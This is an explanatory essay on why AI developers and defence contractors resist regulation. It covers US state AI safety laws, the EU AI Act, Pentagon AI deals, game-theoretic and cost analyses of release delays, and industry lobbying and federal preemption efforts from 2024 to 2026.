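# Why AI companies and defence contractors resist regulation

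## The companies, the rules and the three claims

Many companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and many that supply armed forces, resist regulation of their products. Some campaign openly against a proposed law. Others ask legislators to narrow or delay it, or argue that their own voluntary promises are enough. Their usual reasons are that the rule costs more than it is worth, that a rival would do the same work anyway, and that nobody can get competitors to hold back together. However, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, supported the AI safety law that Illinois passed in 2026, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

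### Frontier developers and military suppliers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American examples are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok), now part of his rocket company SpaceX. Laws in California, New York and Illinois cover developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and reserve the heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* estimates that only a handful of companies meet that test today.

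A military supplier is any company that sells weapons, software or AI models to armed forces. The five largest in the United States are Lockheed Martin, RTX, Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics and Boeing. People in the trade call them primes because they hold the main contracts on large weapons programmes and hire smaller firms as subcontractors. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, and Anduril, which builds drones and the software that runs them, are newer and came out of the technology industry.

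Frontier developers now belong to this second group too. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense picked Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI tools for national security work (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). In May 2026 it announced agreements to run commercial AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) lists seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) adds Oracle. Anthropic was on neither list, because it had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the department had labelled it a supply-chain risk in March. By the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok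 had joined Gemini on the department's general AI portal (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

The money on offer is considerable. The Trump administration asked for about $1.45 trillion in defence spending for fiscal year 2027, including $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Congress may grant less.

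Regulation still affects the two groups differently. A frontier developer sells mostly to businesses and consumers, so a law on its models can affect nearly all its revenue. A prime contractor depends far more on a government that is both its customer and its regulator, so many of the rules that matter to it are contract terms or provisions in the annual defence bill (the National Defense Authorization Act).

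### The rules at stake

California and New York require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives them 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* puts the New York penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both are mainly disclosure laws, since the developer writes its own framework and the state can penalise it for failing to publish or report.

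Illinois added a check on whether developers follow what they publish. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. According to the National Law Review's breakdown, only the annual disclosure statements and the ban on false statements begin at the start of 2027, which The Paypers gives as the law's effective date. The audits, frameworks and incident reports are not required until 1 January 2028.

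The European Union allows larger fines. Article 101 of its AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the act's timetable, that power began on 2 August 2026. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million, 200 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

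Liability applies after the event, when a court holds a company responsible for harm or misconduct. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so claims of injury fall mostly under ordinary state law. Illinois legislators amended SB 315 to make clear that it gives private citizens no new right to sue, which leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, and that the company called the suit unfair.

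In the United States, limits on military use of AI are mainly set by Pentagon policy. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase with no clear definition. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write this principle into law and specify what it requires. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the main requirements: operators must be able to supervise and stop a system, the system must record how it selected targets, and no AI may decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

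It is also not law. The House passed its defence bill in July, while Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. In early December congressional leaders were still preparing a combined text for release, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It is unclear whether that text will keep the committee's limits.

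No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human approval. Governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed only to two more years of talks, Anews reported.

Governments can also regulate as buyers. Since 19 October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, has used a new clause in contracts that supply large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors must provide a means of human oversight, report security incidents within 72 hours, and keep government data out of model training unless the contract allows it. Weapons makers face a comparable dispute over the "right to repair", the armed services' ability to fix equipment without going back to the manufacturer. Both chambers'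 defence bills contain such provisions, though the chair of the House Armed Services Committee doubts that they will reach the final version, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

### What counts as resistance

"Resistance" here covers a range of conduct and doesn't imply that a company is right or wrong. Open opposition is at one end of that range. For example, more than three dozen industry associations asked Congress to drop a provision that could restrict share buybacks by defence firms, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*.

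Amendments that weaken a rule are harder to judge. GSA's first draft of its AI clause, in March 2026, prohibited AI components from non-US sources. The agency dropped that prohibition after heavy criticism from industry. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* reports that the final text was narrowed further, and applies only where the language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying. A supplier would say this narrowing fixed an unworkable draft, but it also leaves fewer contracts under the rule. Both can be true, and deciding which matters more requires looking at what the dropped words would have prevented.

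Delay postpones a rule without changing its wording. Illinois legislators pushed SB 315's main duties from 2027 to 2028, a long time in a field where new models come out every few months. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, told a panel discussing a proposed three-year block on state rules that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

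That block would be preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Preemption counts as resistance when the federal rule is weaker than the state laws it displaces, but a strict federal law could preempt the states and still require more of companies. Congress has not yet passed a preemption law for frontier AI, and one sponsor of the leading House bill now wants it to leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

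Voluntary pledges are the least binding kind of rule. On 3 December 2026 the White House met six companies that had signed its AI accord, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they set deadlines of 31 December for an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. The accord has no legal force. Such a pledge may do good, and it becomes a form of resistance only when a company or a government offers it as a reason not to legislate.

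### Externalities and the prisoner's dilemma

Economists use the idea of externalities to explain why companies left alone may take too little care. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. If a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, though they neither bought nor sold the model. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that the state's threshold for catastrophic risk is death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company that weighed only the state's $3 million penalty would have little reason to spend $100 million on preventing such an event. Real companies also fear lawsuits and lost customers, and the people who run them may care about the victims, so their incentive to prevent harm is stronger than the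 penalty alone suggests, though it rarely reflects the full harm to others.

Externalities can also be good. A model that speeds up medical research benefits patients who never pay the developer, and a rule that delays the model delays that benefit. Anyone assessing a rule should therefore count the benefits it delays as well as the harms it prevents.

Competition adds a separate collective action problem, in which a group would do better if all its members cooperated, but each member has a reason to leave the effort to the others. The prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950, is the two-player version. Suppose developers A and B each have a new model and can either hold back for more testing or go ahead. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

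| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes ahead** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by going ahead. If B goes ahead, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by going ahead. A does better by going ahead in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore go ahead and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

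A fine, F, for going ahead lowers A's payoffs from going ahead to 4 − F and 2 − F, so holding back becomes the better choice in both columns once F exceeds 1. If the fine works, nobody pays it, and each company ends up with 3 instead of 2. Companies in a true prisoner's dilemma therefore have a selfish reason to want a rule that binds them all. If they fight such a rule, the table must not match their situation as they see it. Perhaps a foreign rival escapes the fine, one company expects to win outright, or the rule costs them more than they gain from waiting.

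The payoffs may also be ordered differently. If going ahead alone were worth only 2, perhaps because the company fears an accident with its own model, each developer would prefer to wait as long as it trusted the other to wait. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and assuring each developer that the other will wait can solve it without a fine.

The table also includes only A and B. The two companies could cooperate fully and still harm the public, so solving the dilemma does not remove the externality.

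### Three claims that often travel together

The cost claim is that a rule costs the company or the public more than it is worth. For example, the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

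The replacement claim is that if one company or country holds back, another will do what it would have done, so holding back changes nothing. The coordination claim is that nobody can get competitors to hold back together. Speakers often mix the claims. President Trump's case against state AI laws, as summarised in Fox 32 Chicago's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, is that a clutter of state rules is too risky in the race with China. This is a claim about cost, but it also relies on the assumption that China will go ahead regardless.

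Any one of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. For example, a state might order expensive annual audits when auditors have no agreed standard to test against. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the Illinois bill on similar grounds. If the audits find nothing, the rule wastes money and the claim about cost is true. The other two claims would still be false if the leading developer had a model that nobody else could match, so that no rival would replace it if it held back, and if one statute already bound all its competitors.

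In a hypothetical case of replacement, five firms can all write the same targeting software for one army. If one refuses, another delivers it within a month, so the refusal changes nothing. But the legislature that governs all five could ban the software for everyone, and little would be lost if the software is unreliable. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, described something similar after the quarrel with Anthropic. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reported his remark that the department "made sure that we had multiple different providers". The replacement may not have been exact, since Newsmax also reported that one new supplier's contract called for human oversight of autonomous missions, a term close to what Anthropic had wanted.

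The coordination claim can be true on its own when risks add up. Suppose two rival countries each plan to release a model with an independent 10 percent chance of causing a serious accident. If both go ahead, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. If one holds back, it is 10 percent. One country's restraint nearly halves the danger, so the replacement claim is false in this case, and if the accident would be bad enough, restraint is worth what the country gives up. The two may still fail to agree because they lack verification, a way for each to check that the other is keeping its word.

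The claims also support different conclusions. The cost claim, if true, is a reason to drop or change the rule itself. The coordination claim is a reason to doubt that an agreement will be reached or will hold, but it has no bearing on whether one would be worth having. The replacement claim is only an argument against holding back alone. If anything, it supports a rule that binds every competitor, so a company that uses it to oppose such a rule needs one of the other two claims as well.

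## What a rule or a delay costs an AI developer

When a company complains about the cost of a rule, it may mean the staff it must hire, the fines it risks or the sales it loses while it cannot release a finished model. For the largest AI developers, a month of lost sales can cost a thousand times as much as a year of paperwork, so the cost of a rule depends largely on whether it can delay a release.

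### The developer's decision

Suppose a developer has finished a model. It can release the model now, or spend another month testing it and fixing the problems that the tests find. Its decision depends on six quantities:

- B is the profit it loses by waiting a month.
- C is the cost of the extra safety work.
- q is the amount by which that work lowers the probability of a serious accident or misuse.
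- H is the total harm to everyone if the accident or misuse happens.
- s is the share of that harm that the developer itself would bear, for example through lawsuits and lost customers.
- F is the penalty it expects for skipping the work, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

A developer that cares only about profit will wait if

s × q × H + F > B + C

For society as a whole, the fine drops out, because the state gains what the company pays. All of H counts, whoever suffers it. The cost of waiting is also different. In place of B it is W, the value to everyone of having the model a month earlier. Waiting is better for society if

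q × H > W + C

W is larger than B when users get more from the model than they pay for it. W is smaller than B when customers use a rival's model for the month, because the rival then gains most of what the developer loses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting an extra month lowers the chance of a $200 billion disaster by one percentage point, preventing $2 billion of expected harm. Waiting costs the developer $1.1 billion, and the cost to society is the same, so society would rather the developer waited. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, it counts only $200 million of the benefit and releases now. It would wait only if releasing now carried an expected penalty above $900 million.

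The same inequality can also favour release. If the possible harm is $1 billion, New York's threshold for a catastrophe, the month of testing costs $1.1 billion and prevents only $10 million of expected harm. The answer depends on estimates of q and H, and good estimates are scarce. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) called the capacity to measure the expected harms of particular systems "extremely limited". They added that regulators who can't assess a system's risk may be too strict or too lax.

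### Why waiting is expensive

Leads in the AI industry are short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, seventeen models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. A month's delay would use up more than half of such a lead. The count somewhat exaggerates the turnover, since Epoch AI treats any increase in score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error.

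Short leads could also make being first less valuable. Askell and colleagues point out that later entrants can learn from the front-runner's research and from its customers' reactions, and that these advantages may outweigh those of going first. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, which makes it hard to keep a market advantage at a fixed level of capability. But a model that loses its value quickly earns most of its money early, so a month's delay may cost the developer its most profitable month. The size of the loss then depends largely on whether customers switch back and forth between developers or stay with the one they chose first.

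Developers also spend most of the money before they earn any. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that building a model with 10²⁶ computing operations required an investment of about €2 billion. Processors and other hardware made up 97 percent of that, and staff came to €41 million. A developer can't recover this money by holding back the model, so in strict economic logic it should ignore what it has already spent and compare only future gains and losses. But it still has to pay for the capital, which at an assumed 10 percent a year comes to about €17 million a month on €2 billion. That is small next to the lost sales. The pressure is greater on a company that has borrowed against revenue it expected by a certain date.

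A delay can reduce a developer's valuation by much more than the revenue lost. Suppose investors value a developer at 20 times its annual revenue, and a late model makes them expect $1 billion less revenue a year. The company is then worth $20 billion less on paper. If it is about to raise money or list on a stock exchange, it sells shares at the lower price, and the shares its founders and employees hold may also be worth less. The fall is that large only if investors think the revenue is permanently lost. They may also prefer a late model to an accident just after the listing.

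### A month's delay compared with a fine

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, or about $5.4 billion a month. If a delayed release would have brought in a fifth of that monthly revenue, a month's delay would cost about $1.1 billion in sales, or $36 million a day.

The one-fifth figure is an assumption. If it were a twentieth, a month's delay would cost about $270 million. These amounts are also sales, not profits, and serving customers takes a lot of expensive computing. Some customers would keep paying for the older model and buy the new one when it came out, so part of the revenue would only be delayed. But a customer who moves to a rival during the delay may stay there for years.

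The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) puts California's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The table shows how long a delay would cost the developer in this example as much as each of these penalties, and as much as the New York and European Union maximums.

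| Penalty | Maximum | Delay that costs as much |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 40 minutes |
| New York, one repeat violation | $3 million | 2 hours |
| House draft, one violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | 20 hours |
| EU, 3 percent of a $65 billion turnover | $1.95 billion | 55 days |

Under the House draft, a developer would need to commit about 36 violations at once for the daily fines to match the daily cost of delay. Only the European fine is large enough to compare with the cost of a delay of several weeks. For a fast-growing company, it would be smaller than the table shows because the EU bases it on the previous year's turnover.

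A developer rarely has to choose between a fine and a delay, because it can meet the states' disclosure duties and still release its model on schedule. California's law requires a developer to publish a transparency report, including the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, before it releases a frontier model, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. The law doesn't set a level of risk at which the developer must hold the model back.

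The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that New York's RAISE bill prohibited the release of frontier models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm," while California's law, the TFAIA, had no such provision. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul appeared to have agreed with legislators to remove the prohibition by amendment, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In Congress, H.R. 9925 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's summary. Blocking or suspending a model can cost a developer far more than the fines in the same bills. A company that wants to protect its revenue therefore has most reason to fight the clauses that can stop a release, and may accept the reporting duties without much complaint.

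### How much of the harm returns to the developer

A company can't pay out more than it has. If a developer with $50 billion in assets causes $200 billion of harm, the courts can take the $50 billion, and the victims or the taxpayer bear the rest. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment-proof" problem. In the inequality, s can be no higher than a quarter in this case, even if every victim sues and wins. The developer also has no financial reason to care whether the disaster costs $50 billion or $200 billion, since it is bankrupt either way. Askell and colleagues likewise expect AI companies to give too little weight to the very worst outcomes if they can lose no more than they are able to pay.

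Developers escape liability for other harms because nobody can trace the harm to a particular company. Askell and colleagues give the example of people losing trust in what they read online. Many companies' models may contribute to this, so a court would struggle to hold any one company responsible.

But developers also have commercial reasons to make their models safe. A bank that uses a model to handle customers' accounts loses money if the model leaks their data, so it has reason to ask for evidence of testing and to pay more for a safer product. Failures also damage a developer's reputation and may lead to lawsuits or stricter regulation. Insurers can add to the pressure by charging riskier developers higher premiums, so that developers pay now for some of the harm they might cause later. Insurance also raises the maximum amount that victims can recover, but there is still a maximum because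 insurers limit how much they will pay.

These incentives work quite well in some industries. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't compete by cutting safety until little is left. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Buyers of AI are in a weaker position because they can't inspect a neural network and often can't judge how risky it is, and the people at risk may not be buyers.

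Commercial pressure should be strongest against frequent, visible failures that harm paying customers, and weakest against a rare disaster that mainly hurts strangers. Motives other than profit nearly always push towards more care, so Askell and colleagues treat the purely profit-seeking company as a worst case. They warn that treating companies as purely profit-seeking may help to make them so.

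### Estimates of compliance costs

Published estimates of the cost of complying with AI rules come mostly from people with a position on those rules, and their methods are rough. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules than European negotiators were then considering, costed a draft article from the European Parliament that differs from the final AI Act. The estimate was based on each model needing five extra full-time staff for at least three months on San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. The estimated cost was 0.07 percent of the investment in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, or about €1.4 million, and 1.34 percent for a model a hundred times smaller.

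This is a small burden, but the estimate covers the evaluators' salaries and not the time their work takes. The Future Society allowed 5.33 months for the internal evaluation of the largest model. If all of that work delayed the release after training, the developer in the earlier example would lose about $5.8 billion in sales. A sensible developer would do much of it during training, and many developers already run similar tests. Still, an estimate of what a rule costs should first count the days it adds to the schedule, then the people it requires.

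American estimates usually count hours of work. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if all 15 were covered. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups said this was much too low. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the first year's work. Claude's estimate was 1,140 hours, Grok's 380 and ChatGPT's 280.

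Rinehart concluded from this and similar tests that official figures are probably too low. The evidence is weak for the Commerce Department's rule, because one chatbot's estimate was below the official figure, another's was just above it, and none of the chatbots has ever done the work they were estimating. Rinehart himself calls all the estimates "heroic". He also cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which found that one agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours.

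AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* used the same method to estimate that each developer would spend 1,070 to 2,810 hours complying with New York's law in its first year. At $100.61 an hour, the wage that California's official economists assumed for lawyers, the upper figure comes to about $283,000. At $395 an hour, a contractor's rate that Rinehart quotes for software engineers, it comes to $1.1 million. The larger sum is about 0.2 percent of annual sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest subject to the law's heaviest duties. Even if AEI's estimate were ten times too low, the paperwork alone would not seriously threaten such a company.

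*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly concludes that the few developers covered by a more demanding rule could afford to comply. The rule would require them to present a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough.

### When slower adoption is better for society

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built an economic model of how fast a society should take up a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. There is some chance that a disaster will reveal harmful uses of the new technology. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it can't go back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. A sector should switch when

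αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − gₙ)]

N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is the yearly gain from switching. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is the loss if the sector is stuck with the new technology, where δ measures the damage and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. A private firm follows the same rule but replaces δ with γ, the damage it bears itself. Since γ is usually smaller than δ, firms usually switch too early.

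Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an initial 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, after an average wait of 20 years, and a 50 percent chance that a sector can't go back to the old technology. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, the new technology reaches every sector in about 40 years on the best path. In one version, firms count only the square root of the damage multiple, so they treat damages of four times output as twice output. With these values, about 29 percent of sectors should have switched after 30 disaster-free years, but about 92 percent would have if firms decided for themselves.

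Surprisingly, if the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6, the best path takes almost 60 years. A more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and when its benefits will keep growing for a very long time, a short delay loses only a small part of them. This holds only when the damage exceeds what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

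The model gives some support for slowing AI down, though less than the 40-year figure suggests. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20 percent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people mostly discover problems through use, they learn less by waiting, and trying the technology in a few sectors first looks better. The model also leaves out foreign competitors. Regulation that prevented misuse directly could make faster adoption the better choice. Acemoglu and Lensman call the paper a first attempt and ask readers to treat its conclusions with caution. It shows most clearly which way firms err when they bear only part of the damage, but a regulator can't use it to decide whether to delay a particular AI model by a month.

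### The case for the companies

A company can oppose a rule because it covers the wrong things. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* reports that AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, had such broad definitions that the State Water Board warned it might cover Excel workbooks. AEI again asked chatbots to estimate the cost, and got $2 million to $6 million per firm over a decade. That figure is doubtful, but the complaint about the definitions doesn't depend on it. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* reports a similar complaint about rules for frontier models. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, has warned that judging models by the cost of their computing may catch harmless systems and overlook smaller ones that are dangerous.

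Small firms have a stronger complaint than large ones, because much of the compliance work is the same whatever a company's size. In The Future Society's figures, a model with a hundredth of the computing still costs more than half as much to bring into compliance, so compliance takes a share of the investment that is 19 times higher. At the December 2026 panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that conflicting state rules could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. This matters for broad laws on privacy or automated decisions, but it is a poor argument against California's frontier law, which spares smaller firms its heaviest duties, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains. The European Commission has proposed letting somewhat larger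 firms use the simpler paperwork it allows small ones.

Delay can also do harm. In the invented example above, a month of testing prevented $2 billion of expected harm and cost society $1.1 billion. If having the model a month earlier were worth $3 billion to patients, researchers and businesses, a developer would be right to resist the same month of testing.

Finally, a developer may sincerely believe that its model is safer than the regulator thinks. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that such disagreement undermines the usual economic remedy, a tax equal to the expected harm, because developers differ in how risky they think their systems are and the regulator can't observe what they believe. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a system can go straight to the public or must begin with a limited trial, and then use the trial's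 results to approve or withdraw it. A company that stands to lose $1.1 billion a month also has a strong motive to believe that its model is safe, so its opposition to a rule is weak evidence about the rule or of bad faith. The company's behavior after legislators fix the defect it complained about is better evidence.

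## How AI companies oppose rules in legislatures and elections

A bill has to get through committees, two chambers and a governor or president to become law, so its opponents need to win at only one of these stages. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes stopping or diluting a bill in Congress as much easier than passing one. AI companies and their investors use that advantage by lobbying legislators and governors, working through trade associations, spending on elections, and asking Congress to override the states.

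### California's SB 1047

Today's sides in the American debate formed in 2024 around SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

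OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, and Wiener accepted several, dropping a proposed regulatory agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it regulated models based on their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were.

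Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law a year later. It does not require developers to have annual audits or to be able to shut a model down, so the veto had a lasting effect on California's rules.

### Lobbyists, trade associations and governors

Lobbying on a bill is mostly about its wording. A company's lawyers identify the clauses that would cost it the most and send the sponsor replacement text with a reason for each change. The sponsor may accept the changes because the criticism is right or because the bill needs votes, and outsiders often can't tell which.

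Companies often have a trade association oppose bills publicly for them. This spreads the cost, and no single company has to put its name to an unpopular letter. The association also tends to raise objections that all its members share, such as the burden of differing state rules. In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a committee hearing in March 2026. After the bill passed, the CCIA wrote to Governor Ned Lamont in May to ask for a veto, but he signed the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast, the CCIA warned in its letter of "a fragmented regulatory environment".

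New York's governor was more receptive. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and technology trade groups lobbied against it. New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards, and in December Kathy Hochul used this power to bring much of the text into line with California's SB 53. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amendments also removed the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which was the clause most likely to cost a developer a lot of money. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an AI oversight office.

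Hochul could say that matching California spared companies a second, different set of rules, though persuading California to adopt New York's stricter version would have done the same.

### Preemption from 2025 to 2026

A federal law that preempts state laws can set a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more than the federal rule does, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. If Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, a ceiling would void New York's 72-hour deadline and a floor would leave it in force.

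In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop state AI regulation without replacing it with federal rules. They attached a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating preemption language again in November.

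President Trump then tried to act without Congress. A president can't cancel a state law by decree, so Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, relied on lawsuits and funding. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

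The administration got results without winning this legal argument. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced the act in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new version relies mainly on notices, and EPIC complained that it dropped important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Both states were free to ignore the pressure, and other causes may have contributed to these outcomes.

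On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued that preempting state laws would need support from both parties even with the whole federal government involved. In the most serious attempt, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It combined duties for frontier developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about how AI models are built. States could still regulate how people use AI. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reported that two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft.

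Critics objected that a freeze on laws about development would reach well beyond catastrophic risk. Trahan's office itself said the freeze would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers asked Congress to remove the freeze. They were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). They warned that the industry would "weaponize" the provision in court to strike down state measures.

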